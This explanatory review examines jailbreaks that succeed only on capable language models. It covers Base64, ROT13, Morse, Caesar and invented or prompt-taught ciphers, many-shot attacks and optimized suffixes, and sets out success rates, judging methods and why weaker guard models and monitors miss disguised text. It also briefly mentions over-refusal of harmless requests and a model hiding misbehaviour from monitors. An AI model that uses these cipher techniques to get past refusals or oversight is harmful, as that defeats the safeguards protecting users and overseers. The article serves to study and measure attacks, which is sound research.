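# Attacks that only work on capable models, and what they imply for oversight

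## Language models, refusal training and the systems that watch them

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that write text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. People mostly write to them in ordinary language, but the models can also read other formats. One is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data in letters, digits and a few symbols, which e-mail programs use for attachments. In Base64, the question "What is the capital of France?" becomes a string of forty characters with no visible words. A strong model answers "Paris", while a weak model guesses or replies that it cannot make sense of the string.

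Some jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its training taught it to refuse, work only on capable models. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions encoded in Base64. GPT-4 could, and it answered some harmful requests in Base64 that it refused in plain English.

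This is puzzling because one would expect a better model to be better at refusing too, and often it is. In the same experiments, jailbreaks that asked the model to play a character worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. So a gain in ability closed one weakness and opened another. To see how, it helps to know that a model's abilities and its refusals come from different stages of training, which differ enormously in size.

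### Pretraining and refusal training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. Most developers keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI published all the training data for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers don't have to teach a model Base64 or Zulu deliberately. The model learns them if enough examples appear in the documents, which is how Wei and colleagues think GPT-4 probably learned Base64.

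After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow or decline instructions. Developers train it to do both in post-training, which used 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). That is under one percent of the number used in pretraining, and most of those tokens cover chat, coding, mathematics and tool use rather than safety.

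Refusal training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, usually takes more than one form. In fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports 2.1 million examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning mix, with 10,957 in one of its safety sets. In preference training, the model sees two answers to the same request and learns to favor the better one. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) lists 26,706 safety pairs in Olmo 3's preference data, roughly a tenth of the total, so the developers did not neglect safety. But the requests in those pairs average about 54 tokens, a few sentences at most, and a few tens of thousands of short requests cannot include examples of everything the model learned to read from trillions of tokens.

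*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes safety training data, used in one set of experiments, with two harmless requests for every harmful one. Each harmful request was paired with a refusal picked at random from twenty stock lines, such as "I can't assist with that." The harmless requests matter because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that refusals learned from data like this are a narrow special case, triggered by a coarse signal of harm and only weakly connected to the rest of the request. Its experiment compared three kinds of training target: a fixed refusal, a fixed, fluent but irrelevant sentence, and a safe answer written for each request. Training on the fixed refusal resembled training on the irrelevant sentence, and in both cases the model was learning to give one output regardless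 of the input. It is hard to say how far this applies to commercial models. The preferred answers in Olmo 3's safety pairs average more than 600 tokens, so they are very unlikely to be stock one-line refusals.

The narrow coverage shows most plainly in language. Safety data is mostly English, and Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) explain in *How I Aligned Your Model* why it tends to stay that way. Native speakers are expensive to recruit for such unpleasant work, and well-trained models often refuse to translate harmful requests, which blocks the cheap way of making more data. They gave several open models 200 harmful requests in English and in dozens of other languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to none of the English requests and to 13.7% of the translated ones.

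But that result does not hold for every model. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed at or below 0.5% in both conditions. GPT-OSS-20B, however, also refused about 32% of harmless requests built to resemble the harmful ones, though human raters thought some of these were not entirely harmless. Developers can evidently extend refusal well beyond English, but this takes either data or a willingness to refuse more harmless requests. Without either, the model's abilities extend to inputs that its refusal training does not cover, which Wei and colleagues named mismatched generalization.

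### How researchers test a jailbreak

A jailbreak test starts with a set of requests that the model should refuse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used set, StrongREJECT, which has 313 requests in six categories. It includes only requests that the leading models of the time refused when asked directly, and that had answers a grader could check. The tester applies the jailbreak to each request, sends the result to the target model, and passes the reply to a judge, either a person or another program. The attack success rate is the share of requests that draw a harmful, relevant answer.

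The number of tries matters more than one might think. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual definition for n requests with up to K tries at each:

ASR = (number of requests with at least one reply that the judge counts as a success) / n

If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, making ninety tries raises the chance of at least one success to about 60%, without any improvement in the attack itself.

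The simplest judge of whether an attack worked searches the reply for stock phrases of refusal and records a success if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues used this judge on requests translated into four languages that are rare in training data, and measured an attack success rate of 96.0% across three small open models. When a language model scored the same attack on StrongREJECT's criteria, the rate was 2.7%. They also read 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. Neither rate is fully reliable, because nobody had checked the scoring model against human labels, but a gap of 93 points leaves little doubt that the keyword search overcounted successes.

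Souly and colleagues had run into the same trouble two years earlier. An earlier paper had reported that translation into Scots Gaelic beat GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own judge therefore scores two things:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Refusals and gibberish both score zero. Gibberish is common because the jailbreaks that were best at getting past refusal also tended to make the answers worse. Souly and colleagues showed this with a model stripped of its safety training, where refusal could not explain the worse answers.

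For attacks that depend on understanding, a careless judge does worse than add noise. A weak model that cannot read a coded request, and babbles in response, has not refused, so a keyword search counts it as broken. A strong model that reads the request and declines it counts as safe. The judge has then reported the reverse of the pattern that the Base64 example shows, and it could just as easily hide a real one. Wei and colleagues avoided this by labeling replies by hand into three groups: refusals, on-topic answers, and a group for unclear cases, which included replies where the model had not understood. The last group is what makes a weak model's incomprehension visible. (They did not grade the quality of the on-topic answers, so their success rates may still flatter the attacks.)

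Better judges still make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, checked six of them against human labels. StrongREJECT's method agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of one set of 400 replies. On a harder set, which left out refusals, human labelers disagreed with about one in three of the successes reported by the JailbreakBench judge. Both sets were entirely in English, so the results may not apply to attacks that use ciphers or rare languages.

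### What "capable" means

If some attacks work only on capable models, it matters how we measure capability. Capability here means how well a model does on ordinary tasks, and it is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Any one benchmark can distinguish models only within a narrow range of capability, because good models all score near 100% if the questions are too easy and near zero if they are too hard.

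The research group Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and rests on one equation:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the predicted score between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Because the models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can solve for all the capabilities and difficulties together. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A specialized model can score low on the index and still be excellent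 at its specialty, and no general index shows whether a model has a particular skill, such as reading Zulu.

Size, meaning the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), is a common but rough stand-in for capability. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested twelve recent models on questions from Japanese financial exams. Among the nine whose size is public, bigger models generally did better. But Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Kimi K3 by 3.5 points, though both have 2.8 trillion parameters, and one DeepSeek model outscored three trillion-parameter rivals at about half their size.

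Size seems to matter more for obscure knowledge than for general skills. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that small models keep catching up with older large ones on general benchmarks, while accuracy on rare facts still rises with parameter count. Reading a rare language or an unusual code may be more like recalling a rare fact than like using a general skill. If so, a model that ranks lower on the index could be better at reading a strange input than one that ranks higher.

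A model's capability also depends on its reasoning effort. Many current models write out a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working toward an answer, and the user can set how long it is. With the same parameters, Kimi K3 scored 72.5% on the Japanese exams at low effort and 79.9% at maximum, a gap twice the one between Kimi K3 and its successor. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, Epoch AI has measured a rise of 14 index points a year at the frontier, against 6 for models that do not reason this way. Naming the model without the effort setting therefore does not fully specify how capable a test's target was. The setting might well determine whether an attack succeeds if the attack makes the model decode something first.

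### Overseers, and why they are often weaker

Developers supplement a model's own refusals with several kinds of overseer. A guard model screens another model's inputs or outputs for harmful content; *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classes this as a "proxy defense". A monitor looks for misbehavior in the reasoning or actions of an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Human reviewers read samples of the same material, or the cases that the software has flagged.

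An overseer has to understand what it reads. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a guard model unable to decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request or answer written in it. They expected that people without help would also struggle with disguised text. Safety mechanisms are often less sophisticated than the model they protect, but Wei and colleagues concluded that they need to be about equally sophisticated.

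The most obvious reason to monitor a large model with a smaller one is cost. At the list prices that Sugiura and colleagues collected in autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, so an exchange with a thousand tokens each way costs six cents. Having a second copy of Astra read the whole exchange would add two cents, or a third of the bill, not counting anything it wrote. GLM 5.3 Flash would add only three hundredths of a cent, but it scored 57.7% on the exams, where Astra scored 93.6%. Some cheap models are more capable. Gemini 3.8 Flash would add about a seventh of a cent and scored 88.8%. These are customers' prices and a developer's own costs will differ, but anyone screening millions of exchanges a day will be tempted to use a small model.

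Human reviewers cost even more. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have people label 1,361 replies, or just under two dollars each. Their automated judge could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests in about fifteen minutes for less than a dollar.

The need for speed also favors weaker oversight. If a guard model must finish its check before the user sees an answer, every token of its reasoning adds delay. Kimi K3 needed about 1,800 tokens per exam question at low effort and 16,600 at maximum, so a guard model that has to respond quickly will probably run at low effort, where it understands less.

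Developers may also use a weaker model because they trust it more, though this reason applies mostly to monitors. Suppose a developer worries that its newest model might conceal what it is doing. A second copy of that model would be the most capable monitor available, but it could have the same fault and let the first copy's misbehavior pass. An older model with a long record of use is easier to trust, but it will usually be less able to interpret what it reads.

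## What it means for an attack to depend on understanding

A comprehension-gated attack can succeed only if the target model understands a form of input that weaker models cannot follow. One example is the Base64 requests that GPT-4 answered and GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read. Other forms include rare languages and instructions with many nested parts. Here, a model "understands" a form of input if it can read and competently answer harmless requests in that form, whether or not it understands them the way a person does.

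Such an attack succeeds only if the model understands the harmful request and doesn't refuse it, so how often it works depends on two rates. The understanding rate, U, is how often the model understands and competently answers a request in the given form. Testers have to measure U on harmless requests, because when a model refuses a harmful one, they may not be able to tell whether it understood. The refusal rate when understood, R, is how often the model refuses a harmful request that it has understood.

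### The success rate as a product

A model either understands a given request or it doesn't, so the chance of success has two parts:

P(success) = P(understood) × P(success | understood) + P(not understood) × P(success | not understood)

The vertical bar means "given that". For a comprehension-gated attack the last factor is zero by definition, and the second part disappears. A model that has understood the request then either refuses or answers, which leaves:

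success = U × (1 − R)

The formula assumes that harmful requests are about as easy to read as the harmless ones used to measure U. It also counts an evasive or watered-down answer as a refusal. Neither assumption is exactly true, but the formula is good enough to show how the two rates interact.

Some theoretical work on jailbreaks leaves U out. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) divide a prompt into a harmful concept and the wording around it, and let the attacker change only the wording. They prove that, under their assumptions, safety training cannot rule out jailbreaks. One of those assumptions is that the model responds meaningfully to any plausible wording, which in effect sets U close to 1. This may describe a strong model fairly well, but it can't explain why an attack would fail on a weak one.

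Consider three invented models facing the same attack:

| Model | U | R | Attack succeeds: U × (1 − R) | Model doesn't understand: 1 − U | Model understands and refuses: U × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| Middling | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.02 | 0.931 |

The attack has a similarly low success rate on the weak and strong models, but for different reasons. The weak model usually fails to read the prompts but almost never refuses, so the attack will succeed more often once someone improves the model's reading. The strong model can read nearly all the prompts, and it refuses almost all of those it reads.

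A tester who had only the weak and middling models would report that the attack works only on capable models. With the strong model included, vulnerability rises with capability and then falls, so the attack may work only until models become more capable still.

Whether it passes depends on R. If the strong model refused no more often than the middling one, with R at 0.20, the attack would succeed 78% of the time, and the extra capability would have made the model less safe. The strong model's R has to exceed about 0.35 for it to be safer than the middling one, and has to reach about 0.954 for it to be as safe as the model that could hardly read the request.

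More generally, success rises with capability as long as U′/U is greater than R′/(1 − R), where primes denote rates of change with capability. That is, the percentage growth in understanding must exceed the percentage drop in the share of understood requests that the model answers. This growth is limited because U cannot exceed 1. Once a model reads practically everything in a given form, only a change in R can affect the success rate.

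R does not necessarily rise with capability. *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) tested models from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families with attacks that mix a harmful request with harmless tasks. Larger models were not consistently more robust, and differences in post-training appeared to matter more than size. R can also fall from one version to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared three Claude models on two kinds of attack written in ordinary language, which all three could surely read. The attacks succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8, and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

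R also depends on the attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models, including GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. Six of the attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.1, including a well-known one based on nested role-play. GPT-5.1 is capable enough to follow a story within a story, so it was presumably refusing. It seems to be past the stage of being vulnerable to that attack, but another of the 30 succeeded on it 94% of the time.

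### Other attacks that can look the same

Several kinds of attack do more damage on better models without being comprehension-gated. The clearest case is many-shot jailbreaking, in which a very long prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that its effect follows a power law in the number of examples, n:

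expected value of −log P(harmful reply) = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely. C sets the starting point, K is a floor, and α is how fast the examples take effect. If K is zero, a hundred examples divide the left side by about 4 when α is 0.3, and by 10 when α is 0.5. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α and needed fewer examples to reach the same chance of a harmful reply.

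Capability helps this attack, but the attack also works on weak models, because the examples are in ordinary language that they can read. In one comparison, about 128 examples were enough to make every model, from GPT-4 down to Mistral 7B, adopt the harmful behavior. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of power law on the fairly small Llama 3.1 8B. The one hard limit is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Llama 2's was 4,096 tokens, too short for hundreds of examples, even though the model could read each one.

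Anil and colleagues suspect that the cause is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, because performance on harmless tasks improves along similar curves. This is not settled. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) varied the number of examples while holding the length of the prompt fixed, and found that length mattered more, with success climbing sharply near 131,000 tokens. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats the examples as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, which a single safe example can counteract. None of these explanations involves an input that weak models find unreadable. (Some attacks do combine the two, such as bijection learning, where examples in the prompt teach the model an invented code.)

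A comprehension-gated attack is harder to filter than a many-shot attack because the filter has to understand the disguised form itself, whereas a many-shot prompt is a long list of examples in plain English. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that classifying and modifying prompts before the model received them cut the success rate from 61% to 2% in one case, while training the model to refuse many-shot prompts only raised the number of examples an attacker needed.

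Optimized suffixes are another contrast, because they contain nothing for a model to understand. They are strings of apparent nonsense that a computer search finds and adds to a request. If anything, they tend to work worse on larger models. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured success rates of 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on one with a billion, and 4.0% on one with 20 billion. The three models come from different developers, so differences in safety training could account for much of the decline. But *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) found a similar decline within a single family, Gemma 3, with a negligible success rate at 12 billion parameters.

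Size alone does not protect a model. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models of many sizes without safety training and found that the larger ones were only sometimes harder to break. Among Qwen2.5 models with safety training, robustness rose steadily with size. The researchers think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example.

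A correlation between a model's ability and its vulnerability to an attack may not mean that the attack depends on comprehension. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a suffix attack on a version of Llama 3 8B that can stop partway through its layers and answer early, with some loss of ability. The attack worked least well at the earliest stopping point and best on the full model. A comprehension gate would produce the same pattern, but the suffixes have no meaning to comprehend. The likelier reason is that the search for a suffix was easier on the full model. On a second model, ability and vulnerability were less closely linked.

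Finally, an attack may get past refusal equally often on two models but score higher on the more capable one because that model gives better answers. Suppose the attack gets past refusal half the time on both models, and a judge using the StrongREJECT formula rates the quality of the resulting answers at 0.3 for one model and 0.9 for the other. The average scores are then 0.15 and 0.45, a threefold difference due entirely to answer quality.

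Real models do differ in this way. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attack methods on 59 models of up to five billion parameters. Even when an attack succeeded, the less robust families mostly produced repetitive text, and one model repeated a generic phrase where a larger model could have given a developed answer. Those models had understood the request but could give little in response. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on ordinary science questions under 28 jailbreaks. For the role-play and prompt-injection jailbreaks, the loss in accuracy (the "jailbreak tax") was much larger for the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, than for the next weakest, Sonnet 4, and it stayed small for the stronger models.

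### What would show that an attack is gated

A success rate that rises with capability is therefore weak evidence that an attack depends on understanding. To conclude that it does, we need to see weak models respond incoherently rather than refuse, and also fail on harmless requests written in the same form. Testers should also report the success rate on requests the model understood, separately from the overall rate.

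The small models that Wang and colleagues tested illustrate failure by incoherence. Two models in the MobiLlama family gave harmful answers to 53% and 64% of direct harmful requests. An attack that leads up to the request over several turns of conversation succeeded on them only 1.4% and 8.6% of the time. Models that answer most harmful requests when asked directly are unlikely to be refusing the indirect version. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models had failed to follow the conversation, so they had another model rate how relevant each reply was to the attacker's goal. The families that best resisted complex attacks gave the least relevant replies.

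From the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 model to the 1.7-billion-parameter one, success on direct requests fell from 52.9% to 44.3%, while success for an attack that uses long prompts in readable prose rose from 34.3% to 61.4%. The larger model was a little better at refusing and apparently much better at following the attack. Across all 59 models, size had almost no correlation with average success (+0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1), but for two attacks that rely on elaborate written instructions the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50. Averaging over many attacks can therefore hide the fact that some of them depend on a model's capability.

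Still, an irrelevant reply to a harmful request might be a deflection, and only harmless requests can rule that out. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, gave five models harmless and harmful texts in the same ciphers and asked only for the decoded text. They then subtracted one score from the other:

Δ = decoding score on harmless texts − decoding score on harmful instructions

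Across four simple ciphers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded an average of 71% of the harmless texts and 46% of the harmful instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded about 1% of each. Gemini would have looked like the safer model in a test that used only harmful texts, even though it could decode almost none of the harmless ones either.

The gap is only a rough measure of refusal. On one cipher, Claude's exact matches fell from 90% to 58%, but a looser measure of overlapping words fell only from 0.98 to 0.89. Claude seems to have decoded most of the harmful text and changed or dropped a few words rather than refusing outright. The harmless and harmful texts also differed in length and style, so difficulty may explain some of the gap.

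Zhu and colleagues came closer to measuring U itself, because the models they tested had to answer the disguised questions as well as decode them. They read transcripts from three of the models and found that Opus 4.5 had decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Decoding success also correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79).

*Poisoned Skills* (2026) planted harmful instructions in files that AI agents read, and also tried a version with phonetic spelling. The disguise lowered the attack's success rate by 31.5 points on a Llama model and by more than 20 on models from two other families, but left it almost unchanged on a Gemma model. The paper suggests that the more robust models may have failed to recover the request (low U), or may have recognized it and applied their safety training (high R). A control using harmless instructions with the same spelling would have distinguished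 these explanations, but the paper did not include one.

### A study that measured understanding

Howe and colleagues count an attack as successful only on cases the model handled correctly before the attack, so that a lack of ability isn't mistaken for a lack of robustness. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to disguised requests. It tests eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, three sizes of Claude 3 and two of Llama 3. All the requests used word substitution to hide their meaning, and each went to the model both as a single message and spread over several. Some also asked for the reply in a simple cipher.

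Each of the 382 cases was labeled by hand for whether the attack had succeeded and, separately, whether the model had understood the question. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single-message requests, and Claude 3 Opus 93.5%. The small Llama 3 model understood 67.4% and GPT-4o only 52.2%, so understanding didn't exactly follow general ability.

Looking at all requests, asking for a ciphered reply made no notable difference. Among requests that the model had understood, it made a large one:

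| Request | Success, all requests | Success, understood requests | Implied U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message, plain reply | 21.7% | 22.9% | 95% |
| Single message, ciphered reply | 20.2% | 38.6% | 52% |
| Several messages, plain reply | 24.5% | 26.7% | 92% |
| Several messages, ciphered reply | 23.7% | 54.1% | 44% |

The last column is the first success rate divided by the second, which equals U if the attack never succeeds without understanding. Asking for a cipher cut understanding roughly in half but almost doubled success among the requests the model still understood. These effects canceled out, so the cipher appears to do nothing if you look only at the overall rates.

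Gibbs and colleagues expected models to get better at such requests, and newer models do read simple ciphers well. Under the formula, if U for the multi-message requests rose from 44% to 100% and R stayed the same, success would rise from about 24% to 54%.

That projection rests on little data, though. The paper averaged fewer than 50 cases per model, ran each prompt once, and tried only one cipher for the replies. It also counted every refusal as understood, so a model that declined a request only because it looked suspicious raised both U and R. It counted incomprehensible replies as not understood, even if the model had read the request correctly and then made mistakes encoding its reply.

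Comparing only the understood requests removes about half of the ciphered cases but very few of the plain ones, and weaker models probably account for most of the removed cases. The remaining ciphered and plain cases therefore contain different mixes of models and requests, which may explain some of the doubling. Measuring U on harmless requests would have avoided much of this problem. Gibbs and colleagues had written 2,400 harmless prompts in the same disguise, but they used them only to test guard models.

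## Ciphers and encodings

Wei and colleagues used only one harmless question as a control in their Base64 experiment. It asked about a mythical creature, and the answer was "unicorn". GPT-4 answered it correctly in Base64 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. They also sent each model 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. In Base64, GPT-4 answered 11 of them and refused the other 21. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one, refused two, and gave unclear replies to the other 29.

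Nearly all of the difference between the two models was in U, the understanding rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused two of the three requests it seemed to understand, the same proportion as GPT-4, but three cases are far too few to estimate R, the refusal rate for understood requests. The gap between the models was wider for jailbreaks that combined Base64 with other tricks. One of these succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 3% of those to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave unclear replies to the rest.

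One harmless question is a poor measure of understanding, though. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 got the unicorn question wrong in Base64 but still answered 38% of the harmful requests in that encoding. U also has to cover writing in a code, not just reading it. GPT-4 answered 3% of the harmful requests in plain English, 9% when only the request was in Base64, and 34% when it had to reply in Base64 too.

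GPT-4 did worse on ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. It gave unclear replies to 62% of the requests and answered 16%. Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might follow ROT13 reliably, and they expected each new skill like this to give attackers another method of attack.

### Which models could converse in cipher

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could hold a whole conversation in cipher. Their framework, CipherChat, explains a cipher to the model, shows it a few examples, and then continues in that cipher. They ran it on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in English and Chinese, with 199 requests in each of 11 categories of harm. For each cipher, people marked whether 50 replies about crime were natural and relevant. A coherent refusal passed this check, so the pass rate is a reasonable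 estimate of U.

In English-language tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no coherent replies in Morse code or in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4's replies were coherent 86% of the time in Morse and 94% in Caesar. Claude 2, Falcon 180B and three sizes of Llama 2 gave no coherent replies in Caesar, and 8% of replies from OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 were coherent. In ASCII, which writes each character as a number, 96% of Claude 2's replies were coherent, compared with no more than 10% for Falcon 180B, text-davinci-003 or any of the Llama 2 models.

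Claude 2 could read ASCII but refused the requests, and none of its replies in ASCII was harmful. GPT-4, by contrast, gave harmful replies to 55% of the crime requests in Morse and 73% of those in Caesar.

Three encodings were readable enough for both GPT models to allow a comparison of how often they complied once they had understood. The last column divides the rate of harmful replies by the rate of coherent ones:

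| Encoding | Model | Coherent replies | Harmful replies | Harmful ÷ coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII (English) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 37.2% | 78% |
| ASCII (English) | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.3% | 68% |
| UTF (Chinese) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 39.2% | 75% |
| UTF (Chinese) | GPT-4 | 98% | 46.2% | 47% |
| Unicode (Chinese) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 26.6% | 37% |
| Unicode (Chinese) | GPT-4 | 98% | 10.7% | 11% |

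In all three, GPT-4 complied with a smaller share of the requests it had understood. Each coherence rate is based on only 50 replies, so the ASCII difference could be due to chance, but the two Chinese differences are probably too large for that. GPT-4 was "too smart to be safe" in ASCII only because it understood twice as many requests. In Unicode, it was safer on both measures.

CipherChat's examples were harmful, and when Yuan and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, GPT-4's rate of harmful replies fell from 68% to 2% in ASCII and from 73% to 26% in the Caesar cipher, but only from 55% to 40% in Morse code. The harmful examples therefore accounted for much of the attack's success, at least in ASCII.

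The other control told the model that it was communicating in cipher but kept everything in ordinary language. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies 38% of the time and GPT-4 71% of the time, almost the same rates as with ASCII. GPT-4 may have gone along with the role more readily. Morse and Caesar are therefore better evidence that the attack depends on the model understanding the cipher, because GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to produce any coherent replies with them.

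Yuan and colleagues also tried their own random letter substitutions, which did not work even with more than ten examples. They concluded that models rely on knowledge of real ciphers from pretraining. If that were generally true, the danger would be limited, because a developer could list the well-known ciphers and train a model to refuse harmful requests in each.

### Invented ciphers

Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, challenged that conclusion with ciphers they invented. They first measured how well five models decoded 240 harmless sentences in ten ciphers. On average, the models decoded 36% of the sentences in common ciphers such as Base64, 22% in rare ciphers and 22% in the invented ones. Decoding fell by 79% when the sentences consisted of random characters instead of words. The models evidently filled in much of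 the text from context, so they could have understood a request without decoding it exactly.

The attacks used 50 harmful requests. A later version of the paper added two reasoning models, GPT-5 and OpenAI's smaller open model gpt-oss-20b. The table gives results for an invented code that replaces whole words, and for that code with a second cipher added. The "plain English" column gives results for the same requests sent without a cipher but with a sentence that nudges the model to answer.

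| Model | Plain English: success | Word code: decoded | Word code: success | Two layers: highest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 58% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 98% | 40% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 100% | 26% | 72% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 92% | 66% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 82% | 54% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 90% | 88% | 46% |

The single-layer results do not show that stronger models are more vulnerable. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, had the highest success rate, but it also answered two thirds of the requests in plain English. All the models except GPT-5 could read this code well, so the differences between them are mostly differences in R.

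Adding the second cipher raised the success rate on GPT-4o and gpt-oss-20b, which could still decode most of the requests in at least some versions. It lowered the rate on Gemini 1.5 Flash and both Llama models, which never decoded more than 8% of requests exactly. We would expect this if the extra layer made requests harder to recognize as harmful and also harder to read. The last column shows the highest result of twelve variants, which exaggerates the increases but makes the decreases more convincing.

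Still, some of the numbers don't fit a strict gate, for which the formula caps success at U. Llama 3.1 70B exactly decoded at most 8% of the layered requests, yet the attack succeeded on it up to 46% of the time. Partial decoding probably explains some of this, since Handa and colleagues found replies in which a model had inferred the meaning from a few words. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, probably explain some too. The researchers acknowledge that the judge misclassified some replies and often marked gpt-oss-20b as unsafe because of harmful text in the model's reasoning.

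The results for GPT-5 let us check Wei and colleagues' guess about ROT13. GPT-5 decoded 80% of the harmful requests in ROT13 and answered none of them. It also answered none in the other single ciphers that Handa and colleagues tested on it, except for pictures made of text characters, where 4% of attacks succeeded. With two layers of encoding, it decoded between 72% and 82% of requests, and the success rate never exceeded 8%, or four requests out of 50. The new decoding skill therefore gave attackers little help.

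Handa and colleagues rewrote the 50 requests to be harmless while keeping the dangerous words, for example by asking how to neutralize a poison. GPT-5 answered these correctly, so it was not just refusing anything in cipher. It therefore resembles the invented "strong" model from the earlier table, with a high U and a high R. The trade-off they report, in which better decoders are more vulnerable, describes GPT-4o much better than GPT-5.

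R also depends on which requests the testers choose. On a second test set, JailbreakBench, GPT-4o again decoded 98% of requests in the word code, but the attack succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 40% on the first set.

### Ciphers taught only in the prompt

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) uses an arbitrary substitution of letters, the kind of cipher that had failed for Yuan and colleagues. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to rearrange the alphabet, so no developer can train a model on each of them. The prompt explains the substitution, usually gives harmless examples, and ends with a harmful request in the cipher.

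Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 all scored 0% because their replies, though compliant at first, broke down within a few words into gibberish or vague fragments. Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful replies in all five samples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five, though with little detail. GPT-5.5 could converse in the cipher but mostly used it to refuse. It gave a harmful reply in one of five samples, but in all five when Rivasseau combined the cipher with another known jailbreak.

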